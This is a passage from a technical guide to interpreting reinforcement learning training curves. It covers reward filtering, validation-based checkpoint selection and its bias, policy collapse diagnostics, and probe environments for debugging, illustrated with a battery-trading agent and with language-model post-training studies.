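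Filtering has a similar effect. In GRPO and similar methods, every advantage is zero when all the attempts in a group get the same reward, so many programs discard such groups. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) notes that a task type's share of the remaining data is proportional to its original share times the fraction of its groups with mixed rewards. If two types start with equal shares, but 20% of one type's groups are mixed and 80% of the other's, the remaining data is split 20 to 80. As the model improves, a type's share can rise and later fall, even with fixed settings. The researchers couldn't reconstruct the mix in their own runs because their logs didn't identify the discarded groups.

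Filtering also limits how high the curve can go if it includes only the groups that survive. With eight pass-or-fail attempts per task, a mixed group has at most seven passes, so the mean can't exceed 0.875. When a model improves from 95% to 99% on a task, the filtered mean rises only from about 0.85 to 0.87, while the share of groups that survive drops from 34% to 8%.

Parallel environments can distort the curve when episodes vary in length. Suppose 100 copies of a walking simulator start together. In half of all episodes the robot falls at step 50 and earns 10, and in the other half it walks for 500 steps and earns 100, so the true average is 55. After a fall, a copy restarts immediately, and half of the restarted copies fall again. Just before step 500, about 100 episodes have finished, all of them falls, and the curve is at 10. One step later the first long episodes finish and the curve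 jumps to about 55, although the policy hasn't changed. Stable-Baselines3 avoids this kind of bias in evaluations by dividing the episodes among the copies in advance. The battery agent doesn't have this problem because every day lasts 24 steps.

### Flat and late curves in language-model training

Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, used three methods without a critic to train a 9-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in real software. The mean training reward stayed flat for all three, but the share of held-out test bugs the model fixed rose from 44.5% before training to between 49.7% and 51.6%, depending on the method. Yao and colleagues say they expected the flat curves, because every step samples different tasks and the filter changes the batch further. In the run with standard rewards, the filter discarded or resampled 34.3% of groups.

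Batch composition is probably only part of the explanation. Each step used 128 attempts, eight per task, so a batch held 16 tasks. If success rates varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.4, the batch mean would move by about 10 points by chance, which is more than the whole improvement. This variation can hide a trend from one step to the next, but it should average out over hundreds of steps.

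The way the reward was calculated may also have mattered. The standard reward was the share of tests the model's code passed, while the evaluation counted only complete fixes. Passing all ten of ten tests instead of nine raises the reward by only 0.1, but changes the evaluation result from failure to success. Running saved checkpoints on one fixed set of training tasks would help separate these explanations.

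Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports that reward curves trailed language models' real capability by roughly 50 to 100 training steps. The book covers models trained on one or a few GPUs, mostly with GRPO and its variants, on tasks that a program can grade. Verma adds that the delay is an observation from those runs, not a universal constant.

The main example doesn't show the delay that this rule describes. A 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy on validation problems rose from 1.2% to 5.0% after ten steps and to 29.7% after twenty. The training reward rose from −0.96 to −0.25 in 23 steps, so the two rose together.

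 Verma argues that the model was reorganising internally before either number moved, which is hard to check without a third measure of capability.

Verma also suggests measuring the delay by shifting the training and validation curves against each other until they correlate best. This works if both curves have distinct bumps. Two steadily rising curves correlate strongly at almost any shift, so the best match may be a poor estimate of the delay.

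The policy loss is zero on any group whose attempts all earn the same reward, whether that reward is high or low. In a group of eight attempts, the mean reward is 1 if all succeed and 0 if all fail, but the loss is zero in both cases. Verma describes a 32-billion-parameter mathematics run that had zero loss on 70% of its steps and still learned on the rest. The fraction of groups with identical rewards is therefore worth plotting. *Goldilocks RL* (2026), which chooses training questions by difficulty, plots it beside the mean reward on the selected questions and tracks learning with a third curve, validation accuracy.

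### What to log beside the mean

Agents with the same mean return can have very different spreads. One battery agent might earn €60 every day, while another earns €80 on 90 days out of 100 and loses €120 on the other ten. Both average €60 a day. A histogram or the 5th and 95th percentiles would show the difference.

When a model makes several attempts per task, the best reward is informative as well as the mean. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a system that finds and repairs security flaws, plotted both for each software project. The best reward often reached 1.0 well before the mean rose, and some projects stayed at zero for long stretches, which an overall average would have hidden. But a single high score is weak evidence of skill, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 34% chance of at least one success in eight attempts.

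The mean reward depends partly on episode length. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal or crashes. Reaching the goal in 150 steps scores −150, and crashing after 20 scores −20, so the curve rises as the robot learns to crash sooner. A software issue report, *Implicit assumption that episodes only finish once max_ep_steps is reached*, warns that choosing a model by mean reward can favor quick failures.

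The success rate would show that the robot crashes. Stable-Baselines3 logs it if the environment marks each finished episode as a success or a failure. According to the issue report, this measure works poorly for some tasks, such as those where the agent should succeed as many times as possible in one episode.

When the reward has several parts, the most useful addition is a separate curve for each. If the battery's trading profit falls from €55 to €45 while its shaping bonus rises from €5 to €12, the total falls only from €60 to €57, which looks like noise. The separate curves show that the agent is giving up profit to collect the bonus.

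## Validation reward and the choice of checkpoint

The validation reward avoids the main distortions of the rolling training reward because it comes from one frozen policy on separate episodes, usually with exploration off. People use it to track progress and to choose which checkpoint to keep. The highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck, so the chosen checkpoint's score tends to overestimate its later reward, even if the task stays the same.

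### How a periodic evaluation works

1. After a set number of training steps, pause training and freeze the policy, along with any running averages the program uses to rescale the agent's observations.
2. Run the frozen policy on the validation scenarios in a separate copy of the environment, so that the evaluation doesn't disturb a half-finished training episode.
3. Average the undiscounted returns, and log their number and spread next to the average.
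4. If the average is the highest so far, save this checkpoint as the current best.
5. Resume training, without adding the validation episodes to the batch or the replay buffer.

The fourth step matters because the best policy often isn't the last one. According to the Stable-Baselines3 documentation, performance can drop sharply during training, particularly with DDPG. The library's `EvalCallback` runs evaluations like these automatically.

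A separate environment doesn't provide new scenarios by itself. A simulated walking robot starts each evaluation episode in a slightly different pose, but it has the same body and walks on the same floor.

The battery owner's choice of checkpoint can depend on which days are used for evaluation. Suppose an early checkpoint earns €68 a day on the training days and €62 on the validation days, while a late one earns €74 and €58. An owner who compared them on the training days, even with exploration off, would choose the late checkpoint, which earns less on prices it wasn't trained on.

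### Deterministic or sampled actions

A stochastic policy can run deterministically, taking its most likely action in every state (or its mean action, if actions are continuous), or it can sample actions as it does in training. The Stable-Baselines3 documentation suggests trying the deterministic mode for A2C and PPO because it often performs better. But validation should use the same mode as deployment, because the mode can change which checkpoint scores highest. If one checkpoint earns €74 when run deterministically and €60 when sampling, and another earns €70 and €68, the first is better for a deterministic deployment and the second for a sampled one.

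A deterministic policy can perform badly when the agent can't see everything it needs. A cleaning robot that can't tell two corners apart may make the same wrong turn forever if it always takes its most likely action. Some randomness would eventually make it try a different turn and get out.

The mode also affects how many episodes the evaluation needs. A deterministic policy earns the same amount each time it trades the same recorded day, so one run per day is enough. If the policy samples its actions, its earnings vary between runs, and averaging several runs per day reduces the noise from sampling.

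Language models have more settings that validation needs to match to deployment. Verma describes a 14-billion-parameter model that beat its untrained baseline by 16.7 points with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. When the model used its thinking mode, writing out its reasoning before answering, the trained version scored 23.6 points below the baseline. The number of attempts also matters. In another of Verma's comparisons, training raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts by about three. A developer whose product shows users a single answer would prefer the trained model, but one who can check 64 answers automatically might prefer the original.

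### Last policy, best training average or best validation score

Echevarrieta and colleagues reviewed how reinforcement learning libraries choose the policy they return, and found three rules. Stable-Baselines3 returns the last policy by default, but has an option to keep the one with the highest validation score. Sample Factory and RL Games keep the policy with the highest average reward over recent training episodes.

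They compared the three rules on the PPO runs described in the previous section, which covered seven control tasks with 30 seeds each. The validation rule's starting states were separate from the 500 used to measure each policy's true return. At each iteration, they checked which policy each rule would have chosen if training had stopped there.

They used three measures, which a battery example can illustrate. The policies from the first 100 iterations earn €60 a day on average. The worst earns €0, the best €100, and the last €80. $J$ denotes a policy's true return.

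**Degradation** measures how far the last policy has fallen from the best one:

$$\frac{J_{\text{best}} - J_{\text{last}}}{J_{\text{best}} - \min(J_{\text{last}},\, J_{\text{mean}})} = \frac{100-80}{100-60} = 0.5$$

It is 0 if the last policy is the best so far, and 1 if the last policy is no better than the average of all policies so far.

**Selection accuracy** places the chosen policy on a scale from the worst to the best:

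$$\frac{J_{\text{chosen}} - J_{\text{worst}}}{J_{\text{best}} - J_{\text{worst}}} = \frac{80-0}{100-0} = 0.8$$

For the validation rule, $J_{\text{best}}$ also covers the policies that training would have reached if it had used the time spent on validation, so this measure accounts for the training time lost to validation.

**Selection efficiency** is the fraction of the run needed to first reach the chosen policy's return. If a 100-iteration run first reaches €80 at iteration 40 and the last policy also earns €80, choosing the last policy has an efficiency of 0.4, because the other 60 iterations didn't improve the result.

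The researchers split each run into early, middle and late stages, giving 21 combinations of task and stage. The table counts the combinations in which the median was at least 0.75.

| Rule | High accuracy | High efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Last policy | 20 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| Best training average | 20 of 21 | 12 of 21 |
| Best validation score | 21 of 21 | 19 of 21 |

Keeping the last policy did well on the accuracy measure everywhere except in the early stage on the four-legged Ant, where its median accuracy was below 0.25. Its median degradation was moderate, ranging from 0.02 on a lunar lander to 0.44 on the two-legged Walker2d.

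A policy with an accuracy of 0.75 can still earn much less than the best one, because the scale starts at the worst policy of the run. If the battery's worst policy loses €100 a day and its best earns €100, a policy that earns €50 has an accuracy of 0.75 but earns only half as much as the best one.

The advantage of choosing a policy by validation score is clearer in direct comparisons. Across all tasks and stages, the policy with the best validation score had a higher true return than the last policy in about 66% of comparisons and tied it in about 8%. The next table leaves out ties and groups the comparisons by degradation.

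| Degradation | Validation beats last | Validation beats training average | Training average beats last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 66% | 75% | 44% |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 95% | 88% | 61% |
| Above 0.75 | 100% | 92% | 80% |

The rise from 66% to 100% partly follows from the definition of high degradation. The last policy is then far below the best one, so almost any reasonable rule would choose a better policy. The comparison with the training average is less circular, and choosing by validation reward also won there. These win rates don't account for the resources used for validation, because they compare policies from the same training iteration. They also don't measure how much better the winning policy was, and the difference may be small when degradation is low.

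The study supports validating when performance fluctuates during training. It gives less reason to validate when performance improves steadily, as it did on the lunar lander. But nobody can calculate degradation without knowing the policies' true returns, so some validation is needed to tell which case applies.

The evidence covers only PPO on simulated control tasks, where validation episodes differ from training episodes mainly in their starting state. Echevarrieta and colleagues note that an off-policy agent may update far more often for the same amount of experience, which leaves more policies to choose from and may require a different schedule.

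The choice of rule also affects which runs people continue. In a preliminary test, the researchers started with the 30 runs on each task and repeatedly dropped the half that looked worse. They used more of the budget on poor runs when they judged runs by the last policy or the training average than when they judged them by validation scores.

### What validation costs

The validation rule in this study ran five episodes per evaluation and limited total validation to about 20% of the resources used for training. The researchers chose this combination of settings from 24 because it gave the highest accuracy in the experiment. This may make the validation rule look slightly better than it is, although they tuned the training average in the same way.

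It is harder to predict how much computation a fixed schedule will need. By default, `EvalCallback` runs five episodes every 10,000 steps. On some tasks, a bad policy is quick to evaluate because the robot falls over and the episode ends early, while a good policy uses the full time limit. On the two simplest tasks, the default schedule evaluated too few policies and missed some of the best, although checking nearly all of them would have taken little computation.

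With a fixed budget, running more episodes per evaluation means evaluating fewer checkpoints. In this study, accuracy fell when the researchers used the budget for longer, less frequent evaluations, because good policies appeared and were lost between them. Five episodes were enough to rank a run's policies roughly. Rankings from five starting states and from 500 had an average correlation between 0.84 and 0.98, depending on the task. But these rankings include the nearly random policies from the start of a run, which are easy to tell from good ones, so a high correlation doesn't mean that five episodes can find the best of the top ten.

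Each evaluation can also use fewer episodes. TD7, a successor to TD3, scores a checkpoint by its worst episode, so it can stop evaluating a new candidate as soon as one episode scores below the current checkpoint's worst.

For the battery, a validation run over 50 days takes 1,200 steps. If PPO uses batches of 4,000 steps, validating after every batch adds 30% to the number of steps simulated, and validating after every second batch adds 15%. Computing time would increase by a smaller percentage, because validation needs no gradient steps.

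### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose the battery's owner compares 50 checkpoints that would all earn €100 a day in the long run. The owner evaluates each one on newly simulated days, and the scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of €5. Choosing the highest score favors checkpoints with positive errors, just as an actor tends to choose actions whose value the critic overestimates. The highest of 50 such errors averages 2.25 standard errors, or about €11, so the winning score averages about €111 although the chosen checkpoint still earns €100.

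The bias grows slowly with the number of checkpoints. The best of 10 checkpoints scores about €108 on average, and the best of 200 about €114. Running more episodes reduces the bias, but halving the standard error takes four times as many episodes, which lowers the average score of the best of 50 to about €106.

In this example the owner loses nothing by choosing the winner, because all the checkpoints are equally good. The harm comes from using €111 as a forecast. When checkpoints really do differ, choosing the highest score is worthwhile, although part of the winner's lead is still luck. If true returns and evaluation errors are both normally distributed, the share of the lead that is real is, on average,

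$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{error}}^2}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ is the standard deviation of the checkpoints' true returns and $\sigma_{\text{error}}$ is the standard error of one evaluation. Suppose the true returns average €100 with a standard deviation of €10. With a standard error of €5, 80% of the lead is real. The winner of 50 scores about €125 and truly earns about €120. If the true returns have a standard deviation of only €5, the winner scores about €116 and earns about €108.

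Choosing a checkpoint by validation reward becomes less useful late in a run. Once training has levelled off, the remaining checkpoints have similar true returns, and most of the differences between their validation scores are noise.

Averaging each score with its neighbors reduces the noise when every evaluation uses new episodes, but it also flattens short peaks, as it does in the rolling training reward. It is safer to pick a few of the highest-scoring checkpoints and run each on many more new episodes.

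### Reusing one validation set

The battery's owner has only the same 50 recorded days for every evaluation, rather than newly simulated ones. All checkpoints therefore share part of the error, because prices on those 50 days may be unusually profitable. The rest of the error is specific to each checkpoint and depends on how well its policy happens to suit those days.

Suppose the shared part has a standard deviation of €4 and the specific part €3. Together they give the same standard error as before, €5, since 4² + 3² = 5². The shared part moves every score by the same amount, so it can't affect which checkpoint scores highest. If the specific errors are independent, the best score among 50 equally good checkpoints averages about €107, instead of €111. The standard error of the difference between two checkpoints also falls, from €7.10 to €4.20.

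This is a good reason to keep the validation scenarios fixed. Echevarrieta and colleagues fixed the starting states for this purpose, whereas Stable-Baselines3 draws new ones for each evaluation by default. Neighboring checkpoints also tend to behave alike, so 50 checkpoints from one run may give far fewer than 50 independent chances of a lucky score.

The drawback is that the shared error never averages out. If the 50 days are €4 more profitable than usual, every point on the curve is €4 too high, and re-evaluating on the same days won't reveal it. This is easy to overlook with a deterministic policy, because rerunning a checkpoint gives exactly the same score, even though the score's standard error as a forecast for new days is still €5.

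The bias also grows as the owner makes more decisions using the same validation days. Trying 20 combinations of settings and saving 50 checkpoints from each run gives 1,000 candidates. If their specific errors were independent and their true returns equal, the winner would score about €110. No agent has trained on the validation days, but the owner has gradually chosen a policy that suits them. An unbiased estimate requires days not used in any of these choices, so the owner set aside 50 test days.

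### How many episodes an evaluation needs

When each task ends in success or failure, the 95% confidence interval around a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ tasks is roughly $\pm 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At a success rate near 50%, this gives:

| Number of tasks | 95% half-width |
|---|---|
| 36 | 16.3 points |
| 100 | 9.8 points |
| 500 | 4.4 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points |

While training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool, Verma first chose checkpoints using about 36 questions from each dataset. The checkpoint from step 750 scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions, but on 500 questions from each it scored 55.6% and 35.0%. Some nearby checkpoints also changed rank, although the same training method still looked best.

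Choosing the highest of several noisy scores could explain the drop on TriviaQA. If the true rate is 55.6%, a score on 36 questions has a standard error of 8.3 points, so 66.7% is 1.3 standard errors too high. With seven equally good checkpoints, the highest score would on average be about that far above the true rate.

Verma recommends 500 questions for choosing checkpoints, reasoning that a half-width of 4.4 points is enough to detect a 5-point gap. If the two checkpoints answer different questions, 500 is too few, because both scores have error and the half-width of their difference is 6.2 points. If they answer the same questions, the calculation needs only the questions on which their results differ. When one checkpoint is right and the other wrong on 15% of the questions, a 5-point difference has a half-width of about 3.4 points, so 500 questions are enough.

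The same calculation applies to returns in euros, using the standard deviation of the daily returns divided by the square root of the number of days. If that standard deviation is €40, the 5 to 20 episodes that Stable-Baselines3 recommends give a half-width of roughly €35 to €18. That many episodes are enough to notice that an agent has learned to trade, but far too few to choose between checkpoints that differ by €5. Using all 50 validation days reduces the half-width to about €11. If two checkpoints trade the same 50 days and their daily difference has a standard deviation of €15, the half-width of the average difference is about €4.

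Error bars like these account only for the random choice of evaluation tasks. Verma later ran a second 500-question evaluation of the search agent's best checkpoint, and its average score fell from 30.8% to 23.1%. A gap of 7.7 points is too large to be explained by sampling error, even on a single set of 500 questions. Verma hasn't found the cause, but says it could be a difference in the question files, the tool description, the answer extraction or the state of the search index. Changing the evaluation script in the middle of a run could shift a validation curve by as much.

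The error bars also don't cover differences between training runs. Verma's runs had a standard deviation of about 5 points across seeds. With that much variation, detecting a 5-point difference between two training methods with 80% power takes about 16 runs per method, regardless of how many questions each evaluation uses.

### Reporting the chosen checkpoint's score

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) report a selected checkpoint's score with an appropriate warning. Their software has a language model grade answers against a written list of criteria. They used the grades as rewards to train a 4-billion-parameter model to follow instructions, and scored ten checkpoints on 81 validation prompts. The best checkpoint, from step 25 of 50, scored 0.795, compared with 0.756 before training. The nominal p-value for the gain was 0.032.

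They state that this p-value doesn't account for choosing the best of ten checkpoints, and that they had no independent test set. The reported effect size implies a standard error of about 0.017 for the gain of 0.039. As a rough estimate, if all ten checkpoints were no better than the original model and had independent errors, the best would show a gain of about 0.026 by luck. The actual errors were probably correlated, which would make the bias from choosing the best checkpoint smaller.

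Rao and Callison-Burch then generated new answers from the original model and the step-25 checkpoint, and had a different language model grade them. The gain shrank to 0.023, with a p-value of 0.243. Selection bias, the different grader or chance could explain the smaller gain. The average training score also peaked around the middle of the run and later declined, which gives some separate support for keeping a checkpoint from that period.

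Testing the chosen checkpoint on a separate benchmark avoids the bias in the reported score. In *Credit Where It Matters*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained language models to complete tasks in a computer terminal. They chose each method's checkpoint by its success rate on 54 to 65 held-out validation tasks, so a method that collapsed late in training could still be represented by an earlier, better checkpoint. They then tested the chosen checkpoints on Terminal-Bench, which they had not used to make the choice.

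The checkpoint that does best on the validation tasks can still be the wrong choice. With one attempt at each of 54 tasks, a success rate near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±13 points. The validation tasks also came from the same source as the training tasks, and the researchers had kept only those that the starting model solved in one, two or three of four attempts. On a different set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the checkpoint they chose for GRPO with the smaller model and one of the two training sources solved 11.1%, while the starting model solved 15.3%.

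## Telling noise, collapse and bugs apart by reading the curves together

Keeping the best checkpoint limits the damage when reward falls, but it doesn't show why reward fell. The cause may be an unlucky evaluation, a fragile policy, a permanent collapse in training, or a bug in the code. Each needs a different response, and telling them apart usually takes several curves and an extra test.

### Why reward rises and falls in sound runs

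A curve moves by chance when each point averages only a few episodes. Suppose each evaluation of the battery agent uses five newly drawn days, and daily returns again have a standard deviation of €40. The difference between two consecutive points then has a standard error of about €25. Even if the policy never changes, about one evaluation in six will be at least €25 lower than the one before.

On a fixed set of recorded days, a deterministic policy scores the same every time, so any movement in the curve comes from a change in the policy. But even a tiny change in the policy can move the curve a lot. *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro et al., 2023) showed that a single gradient step can greatly change a simulated robot's return, even when the policy and the simulator are both deterministic.

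One study took 600 policies from PPO, TD3 and SAC runs on the four-legged Ant. For each policy, it computed 1,000 separate updates, each from a different batch, and ran every updated policy for 1,000 steps. For many policies, some of the updates, up to roughly 10%, gave a return less than half the most common value across that policy's updates. At a 10% rate, a curve with 50 evaluations would show about five deep dips in a run that is otherwise going well.

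To find out what went wrong, the researchers compared successful and failing episodes from policies one update away from the same TD3 policy. The two robots in a comparison usually collected reward at almost the same rate until one made a sudden misstep. On Walker2d, that robot fell and the episode ended. On HalfCheetah, it got stuck in a position that earned little reward, though it sometimes recovered. The failing policy hadn't become worse at walking in general. One bad step probably does less harm to a battery agent, since a mistimed sale loses some of that day's profit but doesn't end the day.

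Policies with similar mean returns can differ in this fragility. Two SAC policies for a hopping robot had similar returns, but one had a curved, unstable gait and was much more likely to fail after an update. Fragile and stable policies from the same run can still be closely related. When Rahn and colleagues blended the weights of two policies from one run, the return rarely collapsed at any point between them, whereas it collapsed far more often when the policies came from different runs. A dip in return therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the run has moved to a different and worse kind of behavior.

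In a follow-up, *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) found that the spread differs a lot between tasks. For PPO on four simulated robots, the standard deviation of returns after one update was 106 on Ant, 234 on Hopper, 265 on HalfCheetah and 799 on Walker2d. They suspected that updates are erratic where the critic tracks returns poorly. The correlation between the critic's predictions and the returns after an update fits this on Walker2d, where it was lowest (0.20), but not on HalfCheetah, where it was highest (0.74) even though the spread was wider than on Ant or Hopper. With only four tasks, whose rewards have different scales, this is weak evidence either way.

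Their remedy lowers the advantage when the critic predicts a heavy-tailed distribution of returns. It cut the spread by about 75% on Walker2d and Hopper, but raised it from 265 to 413 on HalfCheetah.

Large reward swings can occur without a critic. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, trained networks to copy an expert's recorded actions, a method called behavior cloning. The reward on Walker2d swung wildly between consecutive gradient steps while the loss fell smoothly. Unlimited fresh data didn't help, but larger batches and lower learning rates did. The effective remedy that needed the least computation was to keep a running average of the weights and use that as the policy. This is worth trying on an actor-critic agent too, although in the robot tasks the researchers tested it only with behavior cloning.

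An update can also undo earlier learning, because every state shares the same weights. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, analyse a toy policy that shows how. In a battery version, the policy chooses between selling and waiting, and its network describes each situation with a single number $\phi$, which is 1 on weekday evenings and −1 on Sunday evenings. With one weight $w$, the probability of selling is

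$$\pi(\text{sell}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\phi}}$$

At $w = 0$ the agent sells half the time on both kinds of evening. If a batch of mostly weekdays raises $w$ to 0.4, the probability of selling rises to 60% on weekdays but falls to 40% on Sundays. If selling is right on both, a later batch with more Sundays will push $w$ back down. The return can go back and forth like this even though each update is correct for its own batch. Real networks describe a situation with hundreds of numbers, so updates for different situations interfere less, as long as those numbers stay varied.

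### When reward falls and stays down

A large fall that doesn't recover is called policy collapse. The degradation measure from the previous section gives the size of a fall, but not how long it lasts. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah, 2026) uses both size and duration. It trains an Ant for 400 million steps on ground whose friction changes every 20 million, and counts a collapse when the return drops at least 8,000 below an earlier peak and stays down for at least 4 million steps. The size condition excludes ordinary dips when the friction changes, and the duration condition excludes single bad updates.

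Such thresholds have to suit the task. Returns here could go no lower than about −2,000, so an agent that never got above 6,000 could barely fall far enough to count as collapsing. A stricter definition can therefore make weak agents look stable. The battery's owner might define a collapse as staying at least €30 below the best score for ten evaluations.

Researchers first studied this kind of deterioration mainly in off-policy critics. Moalla and colleagues then traced it in PPO's actor, on six Atari games and four simulated robots. They focused on the outputs of the last hidden layer, called features, which are the network's description of a state. These were the main warning signs they logged:

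- **Pre-activation norm** is the size of the values in that layer before the activation function. It grew in every task.
- **Feature rank** is the number of independent directions needed to capture 99% of the variation in the features. A rank of 3 means that the network describes every state with essentially three numbers. The rank fell in five of the six games and in seven of eight robot settings.
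- **Dead neurons** give the same output for every state in a batch, which is zero for the common ReLU activation.
- **Capacity loss** measures how well a checkpoint can still learn. The researchers train a copy of it, for a fixed number of steps, to imitate a randomly initialised network, and record the remaining error.
- **Probability ratios below the clipping range** show how far the policy has moved past PPO's limits. Near a collapse their average fell far below $1-\epsilon$.

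Performance collapsed in three of the games and on three of the robots. The collapse happened sooner with more passes through each batch, but it also happened with fewer passes if training went on long enough.

The toy policy also shows why clipping doesn't prevent this. If the second situation's number is 2 instead of −1, both situations push the weight in the same direction. When $w$ rises to 0.4, the probability of selling goes from 50% to 60% in the first situation and to 69% in the second, so the ratios are 1.20 and 1.38. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, clipping removes the second situation's own gradient once its ratio passes 1.2, but the first situation keeps raising the shared weight, which also raises the second situation's probability. As the rank falls, more states become linked this way and the policy loses its ability to treat them differently. Because capacity loss is also rising, further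 training can't restore that ability.

Several of the usual curves can look fine once the actor has collapsed. With every feature neuron dead, the policy gives the same nearly uniform action probabilities in every state, so entropy is high and can be mistaken for healthy exploration. The probability ratios return to normal because the policy has almost stopped changing. In the game Phoenix, the critic's rank was still high when the actor collapsed. Comparing action probabilities across states is a more direct check.

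Moalla and colleagues reduced the problem by penalising changes in the pre-activations, and then saw no collapses in the two games where they highlight this result. In Atari, trouble began at single-digit ranks, but a moderately low rank can be harmless. Moalla and colleagues used fairly small networks without normalisation layers, so the thresholds may not carry over to other networks.

*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) reports a collapse with the opposite entropy pattern. PPO usually draws each continuous action from a normal distribution with a learned mean and standard deviation $\sigma$. The paper shows that as $\sigma$ shrinks, gradients grow roughly like $1/\sigma$ and the curvature of the loss like $1/\sigma^2$. The same shift in the mean then changes the policy much more. If an update moves the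 mean by 0.05, the KL divergence between the old and new policies is 0.005 when $\sigma$ is 0.5, but 0.5 when $\sigma$ is 0.05.

On an Ant with changing friction, standard PPO's reward collapsed along with $\sigma$. Multiplying the learning rate by $\sigma^2$ prevented the collapse, but the reward stalled slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the better methods. The smaller steps kept the agent stable but did not restore its ability to adapt. When the researchers instead made $\sigma$ follow its path from a successful run, standard PPO did about as well as that run. They conclude that $\sigma$ fully explains why several popular remedies work. That is a strong claim to rest mostly on one benchmark, but $\sigma$ is easy to plot.

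Measures of network health can give early warning of a collapse, but they don't show when it will happen. *AltNet* (2025) reports that inactive neurons increased steadily in SAC, and notes that returns can look stable while a network is losing its ability to learn. In the 400-million-step runs of McCutcheon and colleagues, the share of inactive neurons under the standard optimiser rose faster after about 200 to 300 million steps, around when returns began to degrade.

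In off-policy runs, how fast the reward falls is also a clue to the cause. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes lost learning ability from unstable TD learning, in which the critic's predictions diverge. The instability was catastrophic, while lost learning ability tended to cause gradual declines. So it makes sense to compare the critic's predictions with real returns first after a sudden crash, and to examine the neurons first after a slow decline.

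### Eight joint patterns

The table pairs common combinations of curves with their likely causes. The checks assume that the logged numbers are correct.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Critic loss and reward both rise | Returns have become larger and more varied, or the critic is falling behind the policy | Divide the critic's typical error against real discounted returns by the returns' standard deviation. A steady ratio points to larger returns, a rising one to a failing critic. |
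| Both losses and reward are flat | The agent has learned what it can, or it isn't learning | Compare its return with those of a random policy and a simple rule. |
| Off-policy actor loss and reward both fall | The actor is exploiting overestimated values, or the buffer now holds states with more reward still to come | Compare predictions with discounted returns from the same states. A widening gap points to overestimation. |
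| Training reward rises, validation reward is flat | The agent is adapting to the training scenarios, or it is only exploring less | Run an early and a late checkpoint on the training scenarios with exploration off. If the late one isn't better, reduced exploration explains the rise. |
| Validation reward is above training reward | Exploration and the rolling window lower the training curve, or the validation scenarios are easier | Run the frozen policy on training scenarios with the validation settings. If the gap remains, suspect the scenarios or the evaluation code. |
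| Entropy drops suddenly | The agent has found a good strategy, or it has settled too early on a poor one | Restart several seeds from before the drop with a larger entropy bonus. Higher final rewards mean it settled too early. |
| One evaluation is very low | Few or unlucky episodes, or a fragile policy | Run the same checkpoint on many new episodes. If it still scores low and its neighbors don't, the policy is fragile. |
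| Reward declines for a long time | The agent has deteriorated, or the environment or evaluation has changed | Rerun an old, good checkpoint with the current code. If its score has dropped too, the agent isn't the cause. |

Here are two rows worked through with invented numbers. In the first, a PPO battery agent's curves are flat after 2 million steps, with policy loss just below zero, critic loss at about 0.3 and earnings of €1 a day. The owner tests some alternatives on the 50 validation days. Random trading loses €3 a day, doing nothing earns €0, and a rule that buys at 03:00 and sells at 18:00 earns €48. The best schedule in hindsight, computed from the recorded prices, earns €95. The fixed rule earns far more than the agent, so the agent clearly hasn't learned all it can.

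Next, the owner looks for the reason. The weights differ between checkpoints, so training is at least changing the network. If they had been identical, the owner would have looked for a bug, such as a learning rate of zero. Entropy fell from 1.10 to 0.06 in the first 200,000 steps, and a printout shows that the agent waits in almost every hour. Buying costs money immediately, and an agent that sells at random rarely earns it back, so buying probably looked like a mistake early on. The owner restarts five seeds with a larger entropy bonus, and four of them reach between €55 and €62, so the owner concludes that the problem was poor exploration.

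In the second example, another PPO agent's validation reward falls from €72 to €0 over 20 evaluations and stays there. The daily differences in reward between the old and new policies have a standard deviation of €40, so the average difference over the 50 days has a standard error of €5.70. A fall of about €70 is roughly 12 times that and can't be noise. The owner then reruns the €72 checkpoint deterministically on the same recorded days. It again scores exactly €72, which rules out a change in the prices or the evaluation code.

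The actor, however, has changed completely. Its share of dead neurons has risen from 12% to 99%, its feature rank has fallen from 35 to 1, and its entropy has risen from 0.40 to 1.09, close to the maximum. The action probabilities are almost the same at 03:00 as at 17:00, and waiting is slightly more likely than the other actions, so the deterministic policy always waits and earns nothing. This is the kind of collapse that Moalla and colleagues describe. The €72 checkpoint is still usable as it is, but it may be a bad place to resume training because the pre-activation norm had been rising for a million steps before the peak. It would be safer to resume from an earlier checkpoint and take fewer gradient steps per batch.

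### Locating a bug

When an agent fails on the real task, the cause could be almost anywhere in the program. A probe environment narrows the search by testing the agent on a tiny task that trains in seconds and has a known answer. The simplest one in *Probe Environments*, from the documentation of the open-source library AgileRL, has one observation, one action and a reward of 1. The library stores the correct value, 1, with the task. If the program doesn't account for the end of the episode, its target becomes $1 + 0.99V$, where $V$ is the predicted value, and the prediction climbs towards 100.

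A sequence of probes can add one ingredient at a time:

1. **One observation, one action, reward 1.** The critic should predict 1. If it doesn't, the fault is in the critic's loss, its targets or the optimiser.
2. **Two equally likely observations with rewards of 1 and −1.** The critic should predict 1 and −1. Predicting 0 for both suggests that the observation isn't reaching the network.
3. **Two steps, with a reward of 1 only at the end.** With a discount of 0.99, the critic should predict 0.99 and then 1. This tests the discounting and the use of the next prediction.
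4. **Two actions with rewards of 1 and 0.** The policy should learn to choose the first. If it prefers the second, the actor loss may have the wrong sign.
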